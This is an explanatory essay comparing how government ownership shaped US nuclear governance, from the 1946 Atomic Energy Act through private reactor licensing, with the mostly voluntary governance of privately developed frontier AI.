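# Government-owned nuclear development and privately developed AI: how ownership shaped the institutions that govern them

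## Who built the bomb, who builds AI, and why it might matter

The United States government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret program that the Army ran from 1942 until after the Second World War. The government paid for the work, owned the uranium, the factories and the designs, and decided who could know about them. By contrast, competing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and sell the public access to them.

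The institutions that govern the two technologies also differ. Within a year of the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, Congress had voted to put the whole atomic program under a single civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. American governance of frontier AI began with promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, and continued with industry bodies and testing arrangements that companies enter by choice. Ownership may explain the difference. If private ownership holds back binding rules, people who want such rules have a reason to favour nationalisation, the transfer of companies or their key assets to the government. But if something else holds the rules back, nationalisation would be very expensive and would not remove the obstacle.

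### The money and the models

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at 2026 prices. In its costliest year it took roughly 0.4 percent of US GDP. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the largest builders of the data centers used to train and run AI, expect combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion of that between July and September, enough to pay for a Manhattan Project about every two weeks. Some of this spending is not for AI, but even half the year's total would pay for ten Manhattan Projects.

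As a share of GDP, the gap is narrower but still wide. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze cites an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centers and AI infrastructure will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year.

Companies also produce over 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. As recently as 2014, universities released most machine learning models, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*; by 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens that Stanford tracked. For 2023, *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists 51 notable models from firms and two from governments.

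Both cases mix public and private roles. Companies and universities ran much of the Manhattan Project under contract, in plants that the government owned. A state can also finance AI firms without owning the industry. Quartz, reporting on the Stanford index, gives private AI investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but adds that Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Ownership therefore has to mean legal title, and with it the power to start, stop or redirect the work without asking anyone, rather than just employing the staff or providing the money.

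### The ownership argument

Laid out in steps, the argument that ownership shapes institutions runs like this:

1. An owner can give orders. If the government owns the plants, the material and the designs, it can close a plant or classify a design by instruction.
2. A government in that position has only to settle which of its own bodies gives the orders. One statute naming one agency will do.
3. A government that owns nothing has to persuade companies, write conditions into contracts with them, or pass laws over their objections.
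4. Persuasion is the quickest of these, since it needs no vote in Congress and no budget. It also gets only what companies are willing to accept.
5. Governance of a privately built technology therefore starts with voluntary arrangements, and binding authority comes later or never.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but it relies too heavily on two of its steps. Owning its plants gives an agency control over them, but doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. Nobody outside the agency has to approve what it does, and an agency whose job is to produce bombs has reasons to be lenient with itself. A single agency may therefore be enough to run a program but still be a poor way to keep it safe.

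The other doubtful step is the claim that laws passed over private objections come late. They often do, but frightened legislators can act quickly. Before September 2001, private guards working for the airlines screened passengers at American airports. Ten weeks after the attacks, Congress had created a federal agency to take over the job, so private ownership caused little delay.

### Binding and voluntary rules

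The argument rests on the distinction between binding authority and voluntary commitments. Binding authority is the legal power to compel, forbid or penalise. For example, a city inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it, whether or not the owner agrees. A voluntary commitment is a promise that carries no penalty of its own if broken. If the restaurant puts up a sign promising free-range eggs and later switches to cheaper ones, customers may complain or eat elsewhere, but no inspector comes.

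A voluntary promise can sometimes be enforced. A consumer agency might fine the restaurant for deceiving people with the sign, and if the owner writes the promise about eggs into a catering contract, the client can sue. Binding rules also vary in strength. A city that only inspects has to find the rats and act on them. If it requires a licence, it can keep the kitchen closed until the owner shows that it is clean, so delay hurts the restaurant rather than its customers.

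A rule also needs someone able to enforce it. A law with no inspectors may change a company's behavior less than a promise to a customer who buys half its output. This matters for AI because the US government is a customer of the AI companies as well as their potential regulator, and it can use its position as a buyer to get what it has not required by law.

### What people have drawn from the contrast

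*Anthropic and Alignment*, a March 2026 article in Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery, considers how the government might enforce its authority over a private AI company. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, Thompson sees two possible outcomes. Either the company accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its AI is used,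 or the government destroys the company or removes its leader.

RDCO's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026) summarises Thompson's follow-up piece on the origins of nuclear weapons and AI. The government funded nuclear weapons from the start, whereas companies developed AI for civilian markets and treat the government as just another customer. Thompson sees a precedent in Robert Noyce, who steered his chip companies, Fairchild and Intel, away from military work because civilian buyers offered a bigger market and faster innovation. But Thompson argues that a government that is only a customer will still demand control of a sufficiently powerful technology, and will turn to coercion when its buying power is not enough. He offered this as analysis, without endorsing what the Pentagon had done.

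Private ownership seems to limit the state more than Thompson's argument implies. If he is right, private ownership lasts only until the state cares enough to end it, and who built the technology then matters less. But Thompson himself notes that the order against Anthropic went further than the law allows, since the statute covers only work under government contracts. A government that needs legal authority to coerce a company does not have an owner's control over it. His two outcomes also leave out the ordinary case, in which a law binds a company and the company keeps operating. Thompson asks for something close to that at the end of the essay, where he recommends new laws and stronger accountable oversight.

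Noah Smith's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion) took up the democratic side of Thompson's argument, that Americans elect their government but not Anthropic. Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, found the same concentration of power on both sides. Her paper *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Its examples include a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI, and an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

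Gibbons does find the analogy helpful on one point. A US president can order a nuclear launch on their sole authority, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. A missile kills within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously at scale. Based on this comparison, Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with those threats.

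Her comparison suggests that state ownership does not necessarily disperse power. The government has owned the bomb from the beginning, yet the president alone can still order its use. Ownership does change who can restrain the person in charge. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit the president's authority over first use, and voters can remove a president. The chief executive of an AI company answers to a board, investors and any laws that apply.

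Tooze (2026) writes in *Against historic normalization* that "political economy" separates AI from the Manhattan Project, and passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb program would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping AI investment in 2026 might well cause one. The more savings and jobs depend on a private technology, the more a government stands to lose by imposing a binding rule on it, which gives the ownership argument a mechanism it otherwise lacks. Chesterman makes a related point with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify control, but slow and expensive to control by the time the harms are clear.

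It is less clear how much this has to do with private ownership. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Tooze's *Financial Times* column also notes that much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington's foreign policy establishment on alert and the funding coming. State-owned programs also create groups that want them to continue, so a government AI program that absorbed 3.6 percent of GDP would be little or no easier to stop.

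### Three answers, and why two cases cannot decide between them

One view is that private development slows institution-building. The need for companies' consent, their lobbying and the investment at stake would each add delay, so a government would take longer to get binding authority over a technology it does not own. Chesterman leans this way in his essay, observing that the actors best placed to rein in AI least want to, and that most states have kept to nudges and soft norms.

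Another answer is that private development makes institutions different but not slower. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies had made their pledges to the White House by the following July, which is less time than Congress took to pass a law after Hiroshima. But this is evidence of speed only if a set of pledges counts as an institution. Anyone who holds this view has to show that such arrangements have practical effects, such as getting government testers access to models, or that they become law.

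Ownership may also be irrelevant, and something else may explain the gap between nuclear and AI governance. The obvious candidate is the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to it, and AI has caused nothing comparable. Secrecy could also explain the gap, because the Manhattan Project had no investors, paying customers or domestic competitors, and so there was no industry to object when Congress wrote the law. Another possible factor is the fear of driving innovation to other countries, which Chesterman thinks is part of why states hold back from regulating AI. The technology itself could matter too. A state can lock up enriched uranium, but Klyman and Piliero point out that no government has a monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge that advanced AI needs, and that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer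 releases it openly. A government could therefore own every AI company in the country and still lack the control it had over the bomb in 1945.

Scholars have noticed all of these differences without separating them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences those works cite include private industry's dominant role in AI, in contrast to early state control of nuclear technology. They also include the intangibility of software, the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of verification, and the lack of any consensus on risk like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz does not rank these differences, and each of the others is an alternative explanation to ownership. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop also contrasted state-controlled nuclear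 technology with privately driven AI, and concluded that AI needs new frameworks for managing risk (FAS, 2026).

Hatz concludes that the comparison is still worth making despite the differences. It is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and the radical proposals of the 1940s, such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, widen the range of options that people will discuss. Hatz also repeats a warning from several of the works that the nuclear age happened only once, so we cannot observe how it would have gone under different conditions.

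That warning applies strongly here, because the war probably caused both things that the ownership argument tries to connect. It led the government to build and own the bomb, and it ended in the explosions that pushed Congress to legislate. Government ownership and quick lawmaking would then appear together even if neither affected the other. Testing whether they are linked requires cases in which they occur separately, such as private reactors operating under the same atomic law as government plants, or dangerous private technologies that Congress regulated without a war.

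Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima, but more than seven and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, so the choice of starting date affects whether Congress seems to have acted quickly on the bomb compared with AI. The government also controlled the bomb before the Act passed. By 1946 the Army already held the plants, the material and the secrets, and Congress had to decide who would take them over.

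## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act was the government's second attempt at a peacetime law for the bomb. The first came out of the Interim Committee, which Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up in May 1945 to advise President Truman on atomic weapons. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an army general, Kenneth Royall, and a private lawyer, William Marbury, worked with the committee on a bill. Notes of the Interim Committee (1945) list both men as present at its meeting of 19 July, three days after the first test explosion and 18 days before Hiroshima. Their draft proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and kept the government dominant in nuclear research.

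### From Hiroshima to the signing

On 3 October 1945, Truman asked Congress to quickly pass what became known as the May-Johnson bill, after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. May allowed one day of public hearings. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, spoke for the bill. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), they argued that the new commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy.

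Many of the scientists who had built the bomb opposed the bill. It allowed military officers to fill the two most powerful posts in some circumstances, so the army might go on directing research in peacetime. Breaking its security rules could also bring prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and other Manhattan Project scientists went to Washington to lobby and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary, but won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some of the scientists also thought nationalising atomic research would be a fatal error, and talked of breaking security rules to force a showdown.

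Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge also complained that the proposed commission would be accountable to no one. Its security rules could hide the decisions people might want to criticise.

May conceded a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement that gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. Groves disliked its weak security provisions and thought the military should have custody of the weapons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), he persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment, which led to a Military Liaison Committee. The committee could object to the commission's decisions and take a dispute as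 far as the president, but could not overrule the commission.

Both bills put the plants and the material under government ownership. According to TIME's *All Over Again*, the senators on McMahon's committee agreed from the start that the United States should keep the bomb's secret, but argued for five months about whether civilians or soldiers should guard the bomb.

| Event | Date | Months after Hiroshima |
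|---|---|---|
| Truman asks Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill | 3 October 1945 | 2 |
| McMahon introduces his bill | 20 December 1945 | 4.5 |
| The Senate passes it | 1 June 1946 | 10 |
| The House passes it | 20 July 1946 | 11.5 |
| Truman signs it | 1 August 1946 | 12 |
| Truman names the commissioners | 28 October 1946 | 14.5 |
| The Atomic Energy Commission takes over | 1 January 1947 | 17 |

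### What Congress put in government hands

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as the U.S. Congress passed it, made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, including any produced later. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the AEC judged capable of releasing large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. A hospital or university could hold some with the AEC's permission but could not own it, and no applicant could have enough for a bomb.

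Congress treated the plants in the same way. The AEC became the exclusive owner of every facility for making fissionable material, apart from research equipment too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Any other "person" who owned such a plant, or made the material without authorisation, risked five years in prison. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The definition of a person included other government agencies, so the army, like DuPont, could not own a plutonium plant.

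A mining company could still own uranium ore, but it needed a licence to sell or ship the ore after mining it, and the Commission could requisition it. Civilian uses of atomic energy also required a licence. Before issuing one, the Commission had to report to Congress on the proposed kind of use and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. Except under the research exceptions, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material. Because an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, this ruled out private nuclear power until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

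The controls on information were broader still. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The definition applied no matter who produced the data, so it could cover a physicist's calculation made without government money or secret documents. Contractors could not let an employee see restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had granted clearance. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

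The National WWII Museum lists looser limits on sharing knowledge as one of the scientists' gains. This is partly right, because the main penalties for disclosure applied only to people who intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to expect that result. But the maximum punishment was death, far harsher than any penalty the museum or the Department of Energy describes in the May-Johnson bill. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist just back from a trip to Washington for a scientists' association, called the final bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

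Congress also abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Holders of existing patents would receive compensation, and anyone who made a new invention of this kind had 60 days to report it. If a patent covered something essential to civilian atomic energy, the Commission could make the owner share it with licensed users for a royalty.

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They served five-year terms after an initial period, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress oversaw the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The AEC had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could summon witnesses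 and demand documents, and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it.

### Orders, budgets and contracts

Because the government owned the plants, Groves had already been able to close some of them without a new law. In September 1945 he shut down one uranium plant at Oak Ridge and put part of another on standby, under a plan that Stimson and the army's chief of staff had approved a few weeks earlier. He also closed one of the two areas at Hanford where workers separated plutonium from spent fuel.

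The AEC worked in much the same way. At least once a year, the president set the amount of fissionable material to produce and decided whether to make more bombs. Congress supplied the money. The Commission then used contracts it wrote to instruct the companies that ran its plants. Every production contract had to bind the company to follow the Commission's safety and security rules, report on its work and accept frequent inspections by Commission employees. The company could not hire a subcontractor without permission.

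The first commissioners used these powers before they had formally taken over. In December 1946 Groves told them that improvements at Oak Ridge would save money and eliminate many jobs at one of the plants. They studied a report from his deputy and approved the change. They also had a panel of labor experts examine the contracts that two companies had negotiated with their unions. They then let the companies sign, subject to further review of the clauses on security and continuity of work.

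No independent agency inspected the Commission, which inspected its own contractors. The Act's bans and licensing rules applied to "persons", a term it defined to exclude the Commission. The Commission could write safety standards for the production of fissionable material, and it owned almost all of the facilities those standards would cover.

People outside the Commission had some legal remedies. If the Commission took someone's property and offered too little for it, the owner could accept half the offer and sue for more. Courts could review the Commission's actions under the general law on federal agencies. But neither remedy gave outsiders a right to enter a plant, or to keep it closed until the operator had shown it was safe. Secrecy probably made lawsuits harder too, since a neighbour who suspected a hazard would have had trouble getting evidence.

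The Joint Committee was the strongest outside check on the Commission and had access to information the public lacked. It scrutinized the Commission's loyalty and performance more than its caution. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), the official history, records Congress and the military demanding more production by the summer of 1951. Legislators who wanted more plutonium were unlikely to be the first to slow a plant down to protect its workers. The complaint from Chicago and Oak Ridge about the May-Johnson bill therefore applied, in part, to the 1946 Act as well.

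### What the Commission inherited

The new chairman, David Lilienthal, had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. He and the other commissioners first met formally on 13 November 1946, spent two weeks touring the sites, and took control at midnight on 31 December. Their first account of the program, the *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), appeared a month later.

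The Commission now held 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where contractors enriched uranium, and nearly 400,000 acres at Hanford, Washington, where they made plutonium. It owned a town of 40,000 people at Oak Ridge. It also took over the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and a research laboratory in Chicago. Three more research sites were under construction.

According to Hewlett and Duncan, the workforce at the time of the transfer consisted of more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees, spread over thirteen states. The AEC's report gives figures of more than 50,000 contractor employees and more than 5,000 direct employees. By either count, most of the people in the government's atomic program worked for contractors.

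To pay for all this, Truman moved $506 million out of the War Department's accounts. Of this, $5 million went to the FBI and the rest to the AEC, which immediately needed $264 million to cover contracts and other obligations it had inherited. Truman's budget for fiscal year 1948 included $250 million for the AEC to spend and authority to sign contracts for another $250 million. By the early 1950s, according to a TIME cover story, the AEC had put $2.174 billion into plant and equipment, more than General Motors had. The US AI testing center, the Commerce Department unit that examines AI models, started with a tiny fraction of the AEC's early funding.

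The Commission could also pay well. Congress had let it set aside civil service rules when the Commission thought this necessary, and the Commission used the exemption to hire senior staff. Its general counsel earned $14,000 a year, $4,000 more than the assistant attorney general.

This upset some senators, who had yet to confirm the commissioners. The hearings began on 27 January 1947 and dragged on for weeks while Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, an old enemy of Lilienthal's, tried to show that Lilienthal had sheltered communists. The committee backed Lilienthal by eight votes to one on 10 March, over seven months after Truman signed the Act, and the full Senate still had to vote. All that time the unconfirmed commissioners were legally responsible for the country's atomic bombs. They relied on the veterans of the wartime project, who kept the plants running.

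### Why it took only a year

The AEC could take over within seven weeks of its first meeting because it had very little to build. It told everyone transferred from the Manhattan Project to carry on exactly as before. Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, became acting deputy general manager, and Groves agreed to serve as a consultant. In a notice that the Oak Ridge plant Y-12 has reprinted, Lilienthal promised staff they would keep their grade and salary.

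There was also very little private property to take, so Congress could ban private ownership of the production plants without putting anyone out of business. The compensation provisions show that some private interests existed, mainly in patents, but the most effective lobbyists were the program's own scientists, who had no shares to protect. Some of them opposed nationalisation altogether, but the change they achieved was in the balance between military and civilian control.

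The end of the war also put pressure on Congress. The Manhattan Project had operated largely on the president's wartime powers, and in early 1947 a temporary agency was still using a wartime order to control uranium. If Congress did nothing, the government would be left with a $2 billion enterprise whose legal basis was running out. AI companies, by contrast, can keep training models without a new statute.

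Ownership explains the first two of these advantages, because it gave the AEC a working organisation and left few investors to fight. The pressure from expiring powers came from the war. A government could own a technology in peacetime, under permanent law, without facing that pressure to create a new agency for it.

The danger of the bomb mattered as well. Vandenberg, a Republican, thought atomic energy had to stay in public hands until nations agreed on international control, and that Lilienthal's liking for public ownership was an asset for the moment. He took this view even though Republicans had spent years attacking public ownership, and one of them, Senator Styles Bridges, attacked Lilienthal's dams as a departure from private property. Vandenberg's reasoning rested on what the bomb could do, so he might have supported nationalisation even if a private company had built it.

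Government ownership did not prevent delay either. Ten months passed between Truman's request for quick passage and the signing of a different bill. Congress could safely take that long because Groves still controlled the whole program. Private owners of a dangerous technology would have been free to do anything existing law allowed during those ten months of argument.

### A monopoly that companies ran

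Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed, part 2* describes the result of the Act as "a virtual government monopoly". That is accurate about ownership, since only the government could own the plants and the fissionable material, but the government did not have the skills to run the plants by itself.

DuPont had built the plutonium plants at Hanford, and General Electric now operated them. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, part of Union Carbide, ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak company, ran the plant that separated uranium with magnets. The chemical company Monsanto ran the nearby research laboratory, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Such a site is called a contractor-operated plant. At Hanford the Commission had almost 600 employees, about half of them military,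 and General Electric had 5,000.

Before they took over, the commissioners decided to keep this system, although the Act allowed them to put every operator on the government payroll. They had enough problems already, and Lilienthal believed in contractors and local management on principle. Hewlett and Duncan describe a similar division at the national laboratories, where the government would keep ownership of the buildings and equipment while universities supplied the scientists and leadership.

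Because the government needed these organisations, they could bargain. When General Electric agreed to take over Hanford, Groves promised it a new atomic laboratory, which the AEC had to build at Schenectady, New York. Monsanto withdrew from the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1947. The scientists had similar power. Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first reactor, warned during the fight over the May-Johnson bill that scientists could not work for the government unless research was free. Vandenberg feared in 1947 that rejecting Lilienthal would drive scientists out of the program and set the country back a year.

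But a contractor could only refuse to work. General Electric could leave Hanford, as DuPont had done, but it could not take the plutonium, sell it to another customer, patent the process or publish the design. A company that owns an AI model can keep the model, sell it, patent the process or publish the design unless a law or contract stops it. In the atomic program, private companies supplied much of the skill, but the government decided what to make and who could have it.

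### Beyond the border

The United States also proposed to put the most dangerous atomic activities under international ownership. The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Lilienthal helped to write, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would control all atomic activities that threatened world security, and license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties they could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs gradually, as each stage of control took effect. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and keep its veto. Neither side compromised, and the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946. The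 AEC took over the American program at midnight that night.

The Act barred Americans from making fissionable material abroad, but Congress had no power over a foreign government with its own scientists and uranium. The Act also closed American atomic work to allies, including Britain, which had been a partner in the wartime project and went on to build its own bomb.

In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, told Stimson that the American lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the AEC took over. By 1954 two other countries had the bomb, which weakened the case for keeping everything secret and in government hands, and Congress opened atomic power to private companies.

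## Private reactors were licensed and government plants were not

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run nuclear reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government's own plants stayed outside the licensing system because the law, like the 1946 Act, required licences of "persons" and did not count the Commission as one. It also exempted contractors who built or ran plants for the Commission. General Electric therefore needed a licence for the small power reactor it owned at Vallecitos, California, but not for the much larger plutonium reactors it ran for the government at Hanford.

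The following decades are a useful test of the argument that private ownership holds back binding rules. Private and government plants operated in the same country, under the same statute and, until the mid-1970s, under the same agency. The private reactors had much stricter rules than the government plants, although the argument implies they should have had weaker ones.

### How a company got a licence

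According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), Congress opened up the industry mainly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, not because the country was short of electricity. Companies also wanted to enter the industry, and had told Congress in 1953 that they could make little progress while secrecy rules kept reactor data from them. The new Act opened up much of the data and allowed private reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to companies. It also required the AEC to both promote and regulate nuclear power, two jobs that Walker and Wellock consider incompatible within a single agency.

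A company had to get permission twice:

1. It sent the AEC a safety analysis of the reactor and the site.
2. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the analysis. So did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts.
3. The commissioners could then grant a construction permit. They needed "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk to the public.
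4. The company built the reactor with its own money.
5. It submitted the final design and safety data. The AEC could license the reactor to operate only after finding that the finished plant would adequately protect the public.

The AEC judged each application separately, because engineers knew too little about reactors to write general standards. It also let construction begin with some safety questions unresolved, expecting to answer them while the reactor was being built. The advisory committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

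Industry witnesses objected to the second step in 1954 because a company might invest heavily in a reactor and then fail to get permission to run it. They asked Congress to change the wording that year and again the next, but Congress left it alone. The AEC could therefore stop a company from running its own reactor, which is a strong form of binding authority.

### The Fermi reactor

The first serious test of the system came in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a joint company of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor named after Enrico Fermi at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The reactor was a fast breeder, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled reactors.

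The advisory committee told the AEC in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Congress learned of these doubts by accident. At a budget hearing in June 1956, a congressman taunted the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, about the industry's slow progress. Strauss replied that the company was breaking ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the committee's doubts. The AEC then offered the report to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on the condition that its members keep it confidential, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor.

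On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important program.

Opponents could challenge the reactor because it was privately owned. The AEC had to issue the company a permit, and the law let people affected by a permit contest it. Three unions, including the United Automobile Workers, did so at the end of August. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, they argued that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property. Several members of the advisory committee testified at the AEC's hearings, which ran from January to August 1957. The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959.

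The unions then went to court. In June 1960 a divided appeals court ruled that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that the AEC could put off its definitive safety finding, partly because problems that looked insuperable in 1961 might be solved by the time the reactor was ready. The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse permission to operate once the company had spent heavily. Brennan answered that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment, and that the company had built at its own risk.

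Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency would want to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, but withdrew an amendment on the subject after the bill's manager assured him that a construction permit and a licence were the same thing.

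The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though little radiation escaped and nobody was hurt. It restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

The unions lost, and the company kept building during the case. The process failed to stop a doubtful reactor, but it forced the AEC to defend its decision in public and let opponents question the government's own experts. It also led to a Supreme Court opinion stating that finishing a reactor gave its owner no automatic right to run it. People living near Hanford could not have started such a case, because the government reactors there had no permit to contest.

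### Insurers and Congress

Companies also worried about paying for an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage for each reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a severe accident near a city might cost much more. Consolidated Edison's chairman said the company would build its Indian Point plant near New York City but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant it was building for another utility unless a law addressed the problem.

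The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed that August, added $500 million of government coverage to the $60 million of private coverage. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1956, wanted to limit what the government might have to pay for the industry, and he picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily.

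Anderson, still angry about the Fermi permit, used the insurance bill to change how the AEC issued licences. His amendments gave the advisory committee a basis in law, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but, according to Walker and Wellock, accepted them to avoid endangering the insurance. Congress could demand new safeguards because private companies, and the agency that wanted them to invest, needed it to pass the bill. The AEC did not have to satisfy an insurer before it started a reactor at one of its own sites.

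The new safeguards had gaps. Fenton's encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2023) reports that people who challenged an application could not see AEC files that might reveal safety concerns, and that the National Science Foundation called the hearings a charade in 1973. The insurance also did little to reward careful operators. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell examined a later version of the law, which combined private insurance with a fund the industry paid into. They concluded that charging owners of riskier reactors more, instead of charging every owner the same, would make the industry safer.

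### Private fuel and a separate regulator

The government gave up more of its monopoly in 1964. A law that President Johnson signed that August let companies own enriched uranium and required power companies to own their fuel, instead of leasing it, from mid-1973. The AEC kept the enrichment plants and sold their services to private customers. By the end of 1974, American utilities had 233 nuclear generating units in operation, under construction or on order (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*).

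The government kept control of nuclear material after giving up ownership of it. A utility that owned its uranium still needed a licence to possess it and a licence for the reactor that burned it. The 1946 Act had kept dangerous material out of private hands through government ownership, whereas the 1964 law relied on permission, inspection and the threat of losing the licence.

Meanwhile, the AEC gradually separated its regulators from the rest of its staff. In 1961 it took them out of the general manager's office and had their director report directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved them to another Maryland suburb. After the Fermi dispute, the Joint Committee's staff had considered splitting the agency but advised against it because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit experts. Outside pressure continued to build, and in 1971 a court ruled in a case about Maryland's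 Calvert Cliffs plant that reactors needed environmental impact statements.

Congress split the AEC in October 1974. According to Rothwell's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (1992), development went to a new agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and public health and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For the twenty years between the first licensing law and the split, the agency that regulated private reactors was also trying to get more of them built.

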